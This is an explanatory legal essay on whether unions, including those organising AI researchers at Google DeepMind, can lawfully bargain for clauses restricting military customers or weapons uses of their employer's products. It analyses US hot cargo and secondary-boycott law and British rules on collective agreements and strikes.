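# Can workers restrict by contract what their employer's products are used for?

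## What an end-use clause is and the legal questions it raises

An end-use clause is a term in a collective agreement that limits whom an employer supplies or what customers may use its products for. Collective agreements are made between a trade union and an employer, and mostly cover pay, hours and working conditions. Management has normally chosen the customers. But dockworkers, arms workers, builders and, more recently, AI researchers have objected to particular customers or uses, and some have tried to get a limit in writing. The legal questions are whether they can do that lawfully and whether the limit would be enforceable.

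The cases suggest that workers can use some kinds of clause, within limits, but fairly clearly not others. In the United States, courts enforce collective agreements, but federal law forbids most agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will stop dealing with another firm (hot cargo clauses), as well as strikes to obtain them. In Britain, employers and unions have more freedom in what they agree, but the employer's promise is not normally legally binding unless they state in writing that it is, and the law protects a strike for it only where the dispute is mainly about employment matters. Clauses about the workers themselves have better prospects than clauses about the company's sales, because a promise not to punish people who decline certain work looks much more like an ordinary term of employment. In the US, though, even that promise can violate the hot cargo ban if it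 amounts to a boycott of one particular firm.

The usual alternative is a policy that the company adopts by itself, and Google's record shows its weakness. In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it quietly removed the commitment from its website (Fortune, 2026), and the staff had no contract they could cite against the change. In May 2026 London employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, asked Google to recognise two unions as bargaining agents for the staff. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that a vote was near, that a win would let the union negotiate for about 1,200 people, and that the organisers wanted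 the collective agreement to include a right to refuse certain projects.

### Four sample clauses

Such demands can take several legal forms, and the form often matters more to a court than the cause behind it. Suppose that the union at an AI company proposes these terms:

- Customer clause: "The company will not supply its AI models or services to the armed forces of [a named country]."
- Application clause: "The company will not supply its AI models or services to any customer for use in weapons that choose their targets without human approval."
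- Refusal clause: "No employee need work on a project for the customer or the use named above, and the company will not discipline or disadvantage anyone who declines."
- Consultation clause: "Before signing a contract with any military customer, the company will inform the union and discuss the contract with it, but the decision remains the company's."

The customer clause would stop the company from selling the named army even a payroll assistant. The application clause would allow that sale but forbid the company from supplying a targeting system to anyone, including allies. The application clause is harder to enforce, because a firm that sells a general-purpose model may not know what a military customer does with it. Under the refusal clause, the company can still take the contract if it finds willing staff. The consultation clause gives the union information and a hearing but no veto.

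The demands in London come close to all four. According to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, employees want Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, let workers refuse projects on moral grounds, and create an independent ethics oversight body. Depending on its terms, that body could have more or less power than the consultation clause gives a union.

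### Whether the agreement binds the employer

In the US, either side can sue over a breach of a collective agreement under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947. The US Supreme Court gave the section practical effect in 1957, in *Textile Workers Union v. Lincoln Mills*. The union and the mill had agreed in 1953 to rule out strikes and to let either side take an unresolved grievance to arbitration, a private hearing before an adjudicator. When the mill rejected the union's grievances about workloads and work assignments and refused to arbitrate, the union sued. The Court held that a federal judge could order the mill to arbitrate. The justices concluded that Congress saw the employer's promise to arbitrate as given in exchange for the union's promise not to strike.

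If an AI company signed a lawful customer clause and then broke it, the union would normally take a grievance to an arbitrator. It probably could not call a strike. According to *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that applies the main US labour statute, an employer may fire people who strike in breach of a no-strike promise, except when they are protesting certain unlawful acts by the employer. Delay could also limit what the union recovers. The Lincoln mill had shut by the time the Court ruled, so the union could still pursue back pay but could not restore the old workloads. An arbitrator who rules a year after a delivery may likewise be able to award only money, and it is hard to say what sum would compensate an engineer for a weapon already in use.

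In Britain, by contrast, section 179 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* requires courts to presume conclusively that the parties to a collective agreement did not intend it to be a legally enforceable contract, unless the agreement is in writing and states that they did. The parties may also choose to make only some parts binding. A union could therefore ask for one extra sentence that makes only the application clause enforceable.

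An agreement counts as a collective agreement for this purpose only if it relates to one or more of the matters listed in section 178 of the 1992 Act, the first of which is terms and conditions of employment. A customer clause in a separate document might fall outside the list, and a court would then have to decide under the ordinary law of contract whether the parties meant it to be binding. A customer clause included with terms on pay and hours would most likely have the same status as those terms.

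*The Demise of the 'Voluntarist Exclusion Zone?'* (Brodie, 2025) traces the political history of the British rule. In 1969, in Ford's case against its unions, the High Court held that the two sides had not intended their agreements to be legally binding. Parliament reversed that presumption in 1971 and restored it in 1974, and the 1992 Act kept it. The union movement had long opposed binding agreements because it wanted to keep judges out of its dealings with employers. But in the 1980s the miners' union asked a court to enforce a 1946 agreement, and the judge answered that parties "cannot have it both ways". Brodie suspects that employers would now resist binding agreements more than unions would.

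An agreement that does not bind the employer towards the union can still bind it towards each worker. An example is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers and another v Tyne* (2024). Nexus operates the Tyne and Wear Metro. Its agreements with its unions are not legally enforceable, but a clause in its employment contracts incorporates their terms. In 2012 Nexus and the unions agreed by letter to fold a productivity bonus into basic pay. Employees argued that this also raised their shift allowances, which depend on basic pay, and an employment tribunal agreed. Nexus then sued the unions, asking the High Court to correct the letter's wording. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because Nexus should have sued the employees, whose legal rights were at stake, rather than the unions, which had none at stake.

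Only some collectively agreed terms become part of individual contracts. Judges readily incorporate terms on pay but are wary of anything that resembles procedure or company policy. Brodie cites *Alexander v Standard Telephones*, in which the court refused to incorporate a clause requiring the employer to select people for redundancy by length of service, because its wording was not cogent enough. Brodie also cites *Hamilton v Fife Council* (2021), in which an appeal tribunal called a promise normally to advertise permanent teaching posts "truly collective" in nature, so no individual teacher could rely on it. A customer clause would have difficulty meeting that standard, since it describes what the company sells and gives no particular employee anything. The refusal clause is much more likely to be incorporated, because it settles what one person has to do at work and what the employer may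 do in response. Brodie predicts that courts will become more generous after three Supreme Court decisions in 2024.

One of those decisions let a union sue in its own right. Three government departments had stopped deducting union subscriptions from their employees' pay and passing them to the Public and Commercial Services Union. The deductions came from old, unenforceable collective agreements, but they had become a term of the employment contracts. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2024) explains that the union could sue under a 1999 Act. If a contract confers a benefit on an outsider whom it identifies, courts presume that the outsider may enforce the term, and the departments could not show that they and their employees had intended otherwise. A union might use the same argument to enforce a consultation clause, since it would have the right to receive the information. But it would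 first have to persuade a court that a duty to consult belongs in an individual's contract, and the older cases are against it on that point.

### Why a strike needs legal protection

Unions rarely win costly promises from employers without striking or threatening to, so the law on strikes matters as much as the law on agreements. Under common law, which judges have developed case by case, a worker who strikes breaks the employment contract. A union that calls the strike commits a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, by inducing the workers to break their contracts. The tort comes from an 1853 case in which a rival employer persuaded a singer to abandon an exclusive engagement. In 1901 the House of Lords held that a railway union had to pay damages for such wrongs out of its own funds, and Parliament responded with the Trade Disputes Act 1906, which gave unions broad immunity.

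Britain has kept that structure. *Industrial Action and Statutory Immunities* (McAlpine and Cabrelli, 2020) quotes a judge's remark that the right to strike there has never been "much more than a slogan or a legal metaphor". Parliament left the wrong in place but stopped employers from suing over it in defined circumstances, which it has narrowed since 1980. Section 219 of the 1992 Act now protects acts "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute", meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer that is wholly or mainly about listed employment matters. The union must also hold a ballot and give the employer notice. If the dispute falls outside the definition, the immunity does not apply and the employer can ask a court to stop the strike.

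Congress, by contrast, gave American employees a positive right to strike in section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. An employer may not fire people for striking over pay, though it may hire replacements. But the right depends on the strike's purpose, and one forbidden purpose bears on end-use clauses.

Suppose a camera maker sells cameras to a drone builder, and a haulage company delivers them. If the camera workers strike for higher pay, they are taking primary action, which targets their own employer over their own work. The strike stays lawful even if the drone builder and the haulier lose money. If the camera workers' union persuades the haulier's drivers to refuse the cameras, that is secondary action, because the haulier has no part in the dispute and the union is using it to put pressure on the camera maker. In Britain, section 224 of the 1992 Act removes protection from secondary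 action, apart from lawful picketing. In the US, the NLRB's *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))* describes the same conduct as drawing a neutral employer into the dispute, and the injured firms may sue the union for damages.

Now suppose that the camera workers have no complaint about pay and strike to make the camera maker stop selling to the drone builder. Under American law, whether the strike is legal depends on its object. The NLRB's guide to strikes gives almost this case as an example. A union may ask Employer A to stop doing business with Employer B, and A may choose to do so, but the union may not strike to force it. If A fires the strikers, it need not take them back. The strike is unlawful if forcing an end to the business is one of its objects, even if it also has a lawful one.

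British law has a narrower test, based on whose employment contracts the strikers are breaking. The camera workers break their contracts with the camera maker, the employer they are in dispute with, so their action is primary. Their difficulty is showing that a disagreement over the firm's customers counts as a trade dispute.

### Four questions for every clause

Any end-use clause raises four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

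One legal question is whether the parties may agree to an end-use clause. An employer in either country can drop a customer on its own, but US law generally bans it from promising a union that it will. Congress wanted to stop unions from using agreements to get what they could not lawfully get by force. The NLRB's *"Hot Cargo" agreements (Section 8(e))* dates the ban to 1959 and describes its main exception, for clauses that preserve the employees' own work.

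An end-use clause raises the question of whether workers may strike for it, since they do not always have the right to strike over a lawful clause. American building unions, for instance, may strike to obtain certain clauses about subcontractors, but not to enforce them once the employer has signed.

Depending on the country and the wording, the union may be able to enforce an end-use clause before an arbitrator or in court, an individual employee may be able to enforce it, or nobody may.

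The labour lawyer Bob Hepple, whom Brodie quotes, wrote of the Ford case that the parties expected "social rather than legal sanctions" to keep the peace between them. An employer that cannot easily replace the workers who asked for a clause may honour it even if no court would enforce it. A company with a large enough military contract may break a binding clause and pay for the breach.

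## The US ban on hot cargo clauses and the carpenters' doors

Section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act, the 1959 ban on hot cargo clauses, mainly determines whether an American union and employer may agree to an end-use clause. Two disputes about doors illustrate most of how the ban works. In Los Angeles, carpenters refused to hang doors made by non-union workers, and the resulting ruling led Congress to pass the ban. In Philadelphia, carpenters refused to hang doors because a factory had already done the cutting they normally did, and the Supreme Court decided that the ban did not cover their agreement.

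### The hospital doors in Los Angeles

In August 1954 the contractors Havstad and Jensen were building a hospital in Los Angeles. Their agreement with the carpenters' union included the term "workmen shall not be required to handle non-union material". Doors arrived from the Paine Lumber Company of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, through the distributor Sand Door and Plywood. The union's business agent came to the site and told the foreman that the doors were non-union and nobody could hang them. The foreman stopped the work, and Sand Door filed a charge with the NLRB.

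Since 1947 the Act had made it unlawful for a union to get workers to refuse goods in order to force their employer to stop dealing with another firm. The union's real objection was to Paine, so this was secondary action, and its only defence was the contract. The union argued that the contractors had promised in advance that their carpenters need not handle such doors, so nobody was forcing the contractors to do anything.

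The Supreme Court rejected the defence in *Carpenters' Union v. Labor Board* (1958), which lawyers call *Sand Door*. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that an employer must be free to decide whether to go along with a boycott when one actually arises, even if it earlier signed a general promise among many other terms. The union might also have won that promise by striking, and the contract would then extend the pressure of the strike to the time of the boycott.

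The ruling left a large gap, however, because employers could still lawfully sign hot cargo clauses and keep to them voluntarily. A union could ask an employer to agree to boycott another firm, but it could not call on the workers to enforce the agreement.

Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought this capricious, because the same boycott was lawful if the employer kept its word and unlawful if it did not. He placed the refusal to handle "unfair" goods in a tradition that included the American boycott of British tea and the abolitionists' boycott of goods made by slaves. He quoted an appeals judge who saw no difference between an agreement exempting tasks because they are dangerous and one exempting tasks because they go against the interests of organised labour. That comparison is probably still the best argument for a refusal clause.

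Congress closed the gap the following year by banning hot cargo clauses, the opposite of what Douglas wanted. A Senate committee had examined seven cases involving such clauses in agreements made by the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. Senators Barry Goldwater and Everett Dirksen described the typical victim as a manufacturer that has a dispute with a union, or whose staff the union wants to recruit. It has customers waiting but cannot ship to them because the hauliers have all signed hot cargo clauses. The Senate first passed a ban that applied only to road carriers. The House extended it to all industries, with Representative Phil Landrum arguing that a contract that was bad in one part of the economy was undesirable in the rest. The ban therefore covers software companies, although Congress wrote it with truck drivers in mind.

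### The wording of section 8(e)

The section makes it an unfair labour practice, a violation of the Act that the NLRB can remedy, for a union and an employer "to enter into any contract or agreement, express or implied" of the forbidden kind. Both sides commit the violation, and the NLRB treats them as entering into the agreement again whenever they reaffirm or enforce it. A charge must normally reach the Board within six months of the violation, so a clause that nobody challenged when the parties signed it can be challenged years later, when the union invokes it.

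The word "implied" extends the ban to unwritten understandings. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Joint Council of Teamsters No. 38* (1964), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an agreement that required several dairies to get the Teamsters' consent before giving new delivery work to outsiders. The evidence allowed the Board to find an understanding that the union would use its consent to make those outsiders sign its agreement. An employer that drops a customer after talking with its union could face a similar inquiry into whether it made its own decision or had an unspoken agreement with the union.

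Section 8(e) covers two kinds of promise. The first, which includes the Los Angeles clause, is to stop or avoid "handling, using, selling, transporting or otherwise dealing in" the products of "any other employer". This normally excludes end-use clauses, because they concern goods or services that the company itself produces.

The other is a promise "to cease doing business with any other person". This phrase could bar a customer clause, since a company does business with its buyers as well as its suppliers. It came from Senator John McClellan. The draft before the Senate covered only the handling and transport of another employer's products, and McClellan worried that a union and a haulier could get round it by agreeing that the haulier would not deal with the disfavoured firm at all.

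The dairies argued that they could promise not to start new relationships because the phrase contains "cease" but not "refrain". The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Dictionaries treat the words as synonyms, the bill's sponsor had twice read out the amended text with both words in both places, and "refrain" had dropped out of a later printing without comment. The law therefore treats a promise never to take on a customer the same as a promise to drop one.

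Congress made two exceptions to the ban. In construction, a union and an employer may agree on who gets contracts and subcontracts for work at the building site, so a builder can promise to use only subcontractors that have signed with the union. Congress allowed this because the employees of several firms work side by side there. According to the NLRB, the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the exception protects clauses negotiated within a collective bargaining relationship, so a union cannot use it to extract such a promise from a builder whose employees it does not represent. The clothing industry has a wider exception, which lets unions pressure the subcontractors in a chain of production as a defence against sweatshops. *Hot Cargo Agreements in the Construction Industry*, a student comment in a law journal, notes that the clothing exception has never led to much litigation. Both exceptions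 are about which firms do the work, and neither seems meant to give building workers a say in who occupies the building.

### The factory-cut doors in Philadelphia

Taken literally, section 8(e) would forbid much ordinary bargaining. A hospital that promises its cleaners not to hand their jobs to a contractor, for example, has promised not to do business with that contractor. In *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1967), the Supreme Court held that Congress did not mean to ban that sort of promise.

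The Frouge Corporation was building a housing project in Philadelphia that needed 3,600 doors. Carpenters on such projects usually received blank doors, which they cut for the knobs and hinges and bevelled to fit the frames. Frouge could have ordered blank doors but bought ones that a factory had already cut. Under Rule 17 of Frouge's agreement with the carpenters' union, no member would handle doors "fitted prior to being furnished on job". The carpenters refused to hang them, Frouge replaced them with blank doors, and the door makers' trade association filed charges.

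Rule 17 also contained a sentence requiring millwork and doors to carry the carpenters' union label. The NLRB held that sentence unlawful, and the union did not appeal. The NLRB upheld the sentence about factory-cut doors. An appeals court reversed that ruling, but the Supreme Court sided with the NLRB by five votes to four.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, read section 8(e) as a companion to the ban on secondary strikes that reached no further than that ban. If section 8(e) banned clauses that protect jobs, he reasoned, its clothing exception would have let only garment workers protect their jobs against subcontracting, and nothing in the debates suggested that Congress wanted such an odd result. The Court had also ruled earlier that employers must bargain over some kinds of contracting out, and it made little sense to require bargaining over a clause and then forbid it.

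Under the test from the case, a clause's legality depends on what the union was trying to achieve, in light of all the circumstances. A clause is lawful if its purpose is to preserve the work of the employer's own staff, and unlawful if it was "tactically calculated" to serve the union's objectives elsewhere. The deciding question for Brennan was whether the agreement deals with the employer's relations with its own employees.

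There was strong evidence that the Philadelphia carpenters wanted the cutting work and did not care who ran the factory. They refused factory-cut doors with or without a union label, even when members of their own union had cut them somewhere else. In Los Angeles, the carpenters would have hung the same doors if Paine had employed union labour.

Brennan added that a clause can be secondary even if the union has no dispute with the boycotted firm, as long as the clause is aimed at that firm or is meant to benefit people other than the contracting employer's own employees. This is a problem for most end-use clauses. A clause that keeps a company's products out of a war is meant to protect people far from the company. It also does not preserve the employees' work, and may well reduce it. The union would have to argue that employees have their own interest in not helping to make weapons, and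 that this interest is a working condition like any other. The opinion does not rule out that argument, but gives it little support.

In a footnote, Brennan observed that the ban on agreements about the products "of any other employer" mentions both a product and its source. Congress might therefore have meant to forbid objections to the source, such as its non-union status, but not objections to the nature of the product itself. By analogy, a clause that restricts a use, whoever the customer is, may be easier to defend than one that excludes a customer. But the footnote does not discuss the phrase about doing business, which an application clause would also have to comply with.

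Brennan wrote for the majority that the carpenters had used their boycott to keep existing jobs, and he left open whether a union could lawfully use one to win new jobs. Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately to stress that there was no evidence the carpenters had any motive except keeping the work.

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the statute plainly banned a boycott if one of its objects was to stop the use of another firm's product, as this one's obviously was. He also thought these boycotts worse for trade than ordinary ones, because a rule against factory-cut doors may last for ever, whereas a strike ends. Douglas and Hugo Black, who had both taken the union's side in *Sand Door*, joined him. In 1958 Douglas had wanted to leave the policy to Congress, and by 1967 Congress had set one.

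Later decisions draw the same distinction between protecting an employer's own staff and trying to influence another employer's. In *Canada Dry Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (1970), the Sixth Circuit upheld an agreement restricting outside vendors' work for food chains. According to the NLRB, employers in most industries may promise to subcontract only to firms that match union pay, hours and benefits, since this removes an incentive to undercut their own staff, but not to subcontract only to firms that have signed with a union.

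### Control over the work

The Philadelphia carpenters had also refused to hang doors for three other contractors, whose clients had specified factory-cut doors in the building contracts. The NLRB held those refusals unlawful because the contractors had no power to use any other doors. The union did not ask the Supreme Court to review that ruling, and the issue came up again ten years later.

In the Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Pipefitters* (1977), a general contractor called Austin was building a home for the aged. Its specifications called for climate-control units with internal pipes fitted at the factory. Hudik-Ross, the heating and ventilation subcontractor, had an agreement that reserved pipe cutting and threading for its steamfitters on the site, and they refused to install the units. The Board accepted that the clause was a valid work preservation clause and that the steamfitters had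 traditionally done this work, but it still found the refusal unlawful because Hudik had never had the piping work to assign. Pressure on Hudik could succeed only if Austin changed its specifications or Hudik gave up the job, so the real target was Austin.

Six justices agreed. The case established that a union may press an employer only for something that employer has the power to grant, which lawyers call the "right of control" test. The justices also repeated the rule from *Sand Door* that even a lawful clause does not excuse a strike that would be unlawful without it.

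For end-use clauses, the right of control matters most when a product passes through a supply chain. A camera maker that sells directly to a drone builder controls that sale. A lens maker whose lenses reach the drone builder inside another firm's cameras usually does not control the sale, so a strike to make the lens maker stop it would be aimed at the camera firm. The lens maker can decide whether to supply the camera firm at all, but a strike to end that relationship also falls under the ban on secondary action.

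The longshoremen's container rules tested both requirements on a much larger scale. Dockworkers used to move cargo piece by piece between the truck and the ship. Shipping containers, which firms could pack and empty inland, removed most of this work from the piers. In 1969, after the longest dock strike in the history of the Port of New York, the International Longshoremen's Association and the shipping companies agreed on a compromise. Longshoremen had to pack or empty at the pier any of the companies' containers that would otherwise be packed or emptied within 50 miles of the port. Containers going directly to the owner of the cargo were exempt, as were those going into storage for at least 30 days. A shipping company paid $1,000 for each container handled in violation of the rules. About 80 per cent of containers still crossed the piers unopened.

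Truckers, warehouses and firms that combine small loads lost business and complained to the NLRB. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the Board in 1980 because the Board had defined the disputed work wrongly. The Board then approved the rules in general, because the union was trying to keep longshore work and the shipping companies controlled the containers they owned or leased. But it struck down the rules for some truckers and warehouses, because it found that containers had eliminated the longshoremen's old work there and that the rules took work from other people.

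In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the rules in full, by six votes to three. It held that a union may try to preserve work that technology has made unnecessary, as the Philadelphia carpenters had done, and that the effect on outsiders is irrelevant, "no matter how severe", as long as the union has no secondary purpose. A union defending an end-use clause would therefore have to show that the clause is about its own members' employment, which is much harder than showing that the excluded customer loses little, something it would not have to do.

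### A clause that regulated business partners and survived

An agreement can affect other firms a good deal without breaking section 8(e), if it does not make the employer stop dealing with anyone. The main example is the NLRB's *Heartland Industrial Partners, LLC* (2006). Heartland was an investment firm that bought controlling stakes in manufacturers in the American Midwest. In November 2000 it agreed with the Steelworkers' union on terms for the companies it acquired. Six months or more after a purchase, the union could announce that it wanted to organise the staff. Heartland would then make the company stay neutral, give the union the employees' names and addresses, and recognise the union if a majority signed cards supporting it. In 2003 Heartland applied these terms to Trimas, a maker of fasteners and car accessories.

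The Board's General Counsel, who prosecutes such cases, argued that the agreement restricted Heartland's investments. Two of the three Board members disagreed. The text did not limit which companies Heartland could buy, and one of its directors testified that the agreement had never influenced a purchase.

The majority distinguished older agreements that left an employer free in theory but charged it for using that freedom. One imposed a royalty of $2 a ton on cargo unloaded by non-union workers or members of other unions. Another required an employer to pay twice for work if it used non-union labour, and a third added 40 cents a ton to the price of coal from firms that had not signed with the union. The Board had held that such terms leave the employer "no real choice".

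Chairman Battista dissented. Heartland's companies had to give up their right to campaign against the union and their right to a ballot, and he thought these conditions were so onerous that they amounted to a ban on doing business. He also thought the union had plainly aimed the agreement at the labour relations of other employers. The majority did not decide whether the union's purpose was secondary, or what would happen if an arbitrator ordered Heartland to sell a company that refused to comply. Unless a clause is clearly unlawful on its face, the Board reads it "to require no more than what is allowed by law".

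*Heartland* is most useful to a union that asks for a procedure. A duty to tell the union about a proposed military contract, or to wait a month before signing it, leaves the company free to sign. A duty to pay a large sum into a welfare fund for each such contract would look much more like the royalty on cargo.

### What happens to an unlawful clause

An unlawful clause is void only "to such extent" as it breaks the section, so the terms on pay and hours in the same agreement can survive. The Ninth Circuit held that the Act forbids agreeing to such a clause, whether or not anyone has acted on it.

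In 1959 Congress also banned strikes to force an employer into an agreement that section 8(e) prohibits. One unlawful object is again enough to break the rule, so a union that adds an unlawful customer clause to ordinary pay demands could put the whole strike at risk.

A union can also break the law by demanding arbitration to enforce a hot cargo clause. Nevins Realty employed a superintendent and a porter in a Brooklyn building and always hired outside firms for the cleaning. When it switched to a cleaning firm that employed members of a rival union, the superintendent's union demanded arbitration, claiming that a subcontracting clause obliged the new firm to take on the previous cleaners and keep their pay and benefits. In *Local 32B-32J, Service Employees International Union, AFL-CIO v. National Labor Relations Board* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington held that this demand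 was an unfair labour practice. Nevins's own two employees had never meaningfully done the cleaning, so the clause, as the union read it, was a hot cargo clause. The union had suspended the arbitration as soon as the Board issued a complaint, but it still had to pay Nevins's legal costs.

In that case, the clause was lawful as written but unlawful as the union interpreted it. A union could make the same mistake with a vague end-use clause, winning it because the text looks harmless and then breaking the law by asking an arbitrator to apply it to a particular customer.

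### Limits on selling the employer's own product

Most of these rulings concern goods that an employer buys or handles, or work that it gives to others. No published American ruling appears to decide whether section 8(e) forbids a clause that limits sales of the employer's own product based on how the buyer will use it.

In the dairy case, which comes closest, the dairies had promised the Teamsters not to do business with any distributor of milk or ice cream that had not signed the union's agreement. Independent distributors served 70 to 75 of the dairies' roughly 250 retail routes. The union objected that these distributors did not have to give their drivers the guaranteed week, overtime pay and pensions that its members received. The dairies and the union defended the promise by arguing that the milk belonged to the dairies, so nobody had agreed to boycott the products "of any other employer".

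The Ninth Circuit held that the word "products" includes services such as distribution, so the dairies were refusing the distributors' product. Even if that were wrong, the court said, the clause was still a promise to cease doing business with another person. The court also found the clause secondary in purpose, because whether a dairy would deal with a distributor depended entirely on the distributor's relationship with the union.

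The *Heartland* decision mentions a 1975 case in which the Board found a violation in an agreement that barred a shipping company from selling a vessel unless the buyer signed a contract with the union. Like the dairies' promise, the clause restricted sales based on the buyer's labour relations. A clause against selling to an army, or for use in autonomous weapons, restricts sales on other grounds, and a union could argue that neither ruling applies to it.

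The opposing argument is probably stronger. Section 8(e) contains no exception for good causes. *National Woodwork* exempted some agreements because they concerned the employer's relations with its own staff, and a rule about who may buy the product does not obviously do so. A boycott over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later tested whether a purely political aim makes a difference. An application clause is somewhat easier to defend than a customer clause, because the company can still sell to everyone for other purposes. But the Board can find a violation without a total break between two firms, and an application clause could still block the only purchase a customer wants to make.

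### Clauses that protect a worker's refusal

A refusal clause does not avoid the ban just because the employer promises only not to make its own employees handle certain goods. Congress had such wording in mind when it passed the ban in 1959. The Los Angeles clause provided that workmen "shall not be required" to handle certain goods, and the Senate committee used almost the same words to define a hot cargo clause.

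The dairies' agreement also had such a term. Article 34 protected employees from dismissal or discipline for refusing to serve a firm, or to handle its products, if the firm was involved in a strike or lockout that the unions recognised. The Ninth Circuit called this "tantamount to an agreement" that the dairies would not deal with the firm, and noted that hot cargo clauses usually took this form. If every driver may refuse to serve a customer, and the union asks them all to refuse, the employer can no longer serve that customer.

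Article 34 differs from the sample refusal clause in ways that a careful drafter could use. Besides giving a right to refuse, it forbade the dairies to order anyone to serve the firm. The right to refuse also depended on the unions' view of somebody else's strike, so its purpose was to help in that dispute. A clause looks more like a right to refuse dangerous tasks if it leaves the choice to each employee, covers a kind of work for any customer and lets the employer give the work to someone willing. No court seems to have ruled on such a clause aimed at weapons work. A union that organised its members to use the clause all at once against a single customer would lose most of the advantage of drafting it this way.

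Some refusal clauses are clearly lawful. The NLRB accepts terms that let employees refuse to cross a picket line supporting a lawful primary strike, but not terms that cover every picket line. It also accepts terms that let them refuse work that a struck employer has subcontracted to their own employer, because a firm that takes on such work is helping one side and is no longer neutral. Both rights arise from a lawful labour dispute, which a refusal on grounds of conscience lacks.

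### Whether a government is a "person"

Section 8(e) forbids promises to cease doing business with any other "person". Many of the customers workers object to are armed forces or police, and if a government is not a "person", a promise not to supply an army may fall outside the ban.

The definitions in the NLRB's *National Labor Relations Act* do not settle whether a government is a "person". The term includes individuals, unions, partnerships, associations and corporations. The list omits governments, but the word "includes" suggests that it is open. The next definition expressly excludes the United States and the individual states from "employer", and Congress could have done the same for "person". However, American courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not cover the government.

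The authorities lean towards treating state and local governments as "persons" under section 8(e). In a 1959 case about a county building project in Wisconsin, the Supreme Court held that the NLRB had jurisdiction over the dispute even though one of the parties was a county, which the Act does not count as an employer. The Ninth Circuit went further in a footnote to the dairy decision, writing that "person" includes bodies excluded from the definition of "employer", among them political subdivisions such as counties. The judges reasoned that Congress had deliberately closed this gap in the rules on strikes in 1959 and was unlikely to have reopened it in section 8(e). But the distributors in that case were private firms, so the court did not need to decide this point.

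In the Nevins case, the NLRB ordered the union not to force anyone to cease doing business with the cleaning firm, "the State of New York, the City of New York or any other person". The appeals court narrowed the order only because there was no evidence that the union had taken the same position with other employers. Nobody seems to have argued about whether a state is a person, so the wording is weak evidence on that question.

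None of these authorities concerns the Pentagon or a foreign army. The gap would also be narrow, because much military work goes through private contractors, and a corporation is a person on any reading. A union could perhaps lawfully obtain a promise not to supply the army, but not a promise to refuse the company that builds the army's drones. A court might find that result strange enough to reject the reading that leads to it.

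## American dockworkers and Soviet cargo, 1980 to 1982

On 9 January 1980, two weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, began a boycott of Soviet cargo. Its president, Thomas Gleason, ordered members to stop handling Soviet ships and cargoes in every port from Maine to Texas and in Puerto Rico. He said that members would not carry on as usual while the Russians insisted on being "international bully boys". Unlike the carpenters and truck drivers behind the hot cargo rules, the union was not seeking work or recruits, and it asked nothing of its members' employers.

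The union's order went further than government policy. President Carter had restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union on 4 January, but he still allowed imports and shipments of some grain that the US had already committed to sell. The union refused to handle any of this cargo. In February the State Department's legal adviser told the attorney general that the boycott conflicted with significant US foreign policy interests.

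In two 1982 rulings, the Supreme Court decided whether a business that lost money could claim damages from the union and whether an employer could get a court order to end the refusal.

### The wood from Leningrad

Allied International, an American company, imported Russian wood products. It hired Waterman Steamship Lines, also American, to carry the wood from Leningrad. Waterman hired a stevedoring company, John T. Clark & Son, to unload its ships in Boston, and Clark got its dockworkers through the ILA's hiring hall. The union had no dispute with any of the three companies.

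Allied's shipments stopped completely, and it had to renegotiate its Russian contracts and buy much less wood. On 31 March 1980 it sued under section 303 of the Labor Management Relations Act, which lets anyone claim damages if a union's unlawful secondary action harms their business. A federal judge in Boston dismissed the case, calling the boycott a primary boycott of Russian goods that affected American firms only incidentally. An appeals court reinstated the case, and in *Longshoremen v. Allied International* (1982) the US Supreme Court unanimously agreed that Allied could sue.

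The union argued that the labour statute did not apply, because earlier rulings had not applied it to disputes about foreign ships and their crews. Justice Lewis Powell replied that this boycott did not affect how anyone ran a foreign ship. An American union had told its members not to work for an American stevedore, which was unloading an American ship for an American importer.

The union had a better argument about the boycott's purpose. A refusal to handle goods is unlawful only if one of its objects is to force one party to stop dealing with another. The ILA said it did not care whether Allied, Waterman and Clark did business together, and only wanted to free its members from a morally repugnant duty. Its lawyer, Ernest Mathews, described the boycott to the Supreme Court as a conscientious refusal to take part in evil.

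Powell accepted that many secondary boycotts have this aim. But he wrote that when a boycott can reasonably be expected to threaten neutral firms with "ruin or substantial loss", the pressure on them must count as one of its objects. The union knew how the boycott was affecting Allied, whose managers had tried to persuade the union's leaders to let the contracts go ahead.

This makes it even riskier for a union's members to use a refusal clause together. If the customer or another outside firm predictably suffers heavy losses, the union cannot defend itself by showing that its members acted from conscience. A refusal by a few workers whom the employer can replace is much safer because it doesn't threaten anyone with heavy losses.

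The union also asked for an exception for political disputes. Powell found none in the text of the ban or in the debates when Congress passed it in 1947. Senator Robert Taft had said that nobody in weeks of evidence could tell his committee the difference between good secondary boycotts and bad ones. Powell added that judges would often struggle to separate political aims from labour aims. He also agreed with the appeals court that it was "more, rather than less, objectionable" for a union to use its power against neutral firms for a political cause.

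The ban on hot cargo clauses uses nearly the same words about ceasing to do business as the ban on secondary boycotts, so a court would probably refuse to read a political exception into it too. Arguing that a foreign state is not a "person" would not have helped the ILA either, because its boycott of one government had broken up dealings between private firms.

Staff at an AI company that sells its models to an army could argue that their case is different, because Clark only unloaded the wood, whereas their employer itself made the deal they object to. That might persuade a judge that the company is not neutral. But the Act also forbids a strike to force the strikers' own employer to drop a customer, so the difference probably would not make the strike legal.

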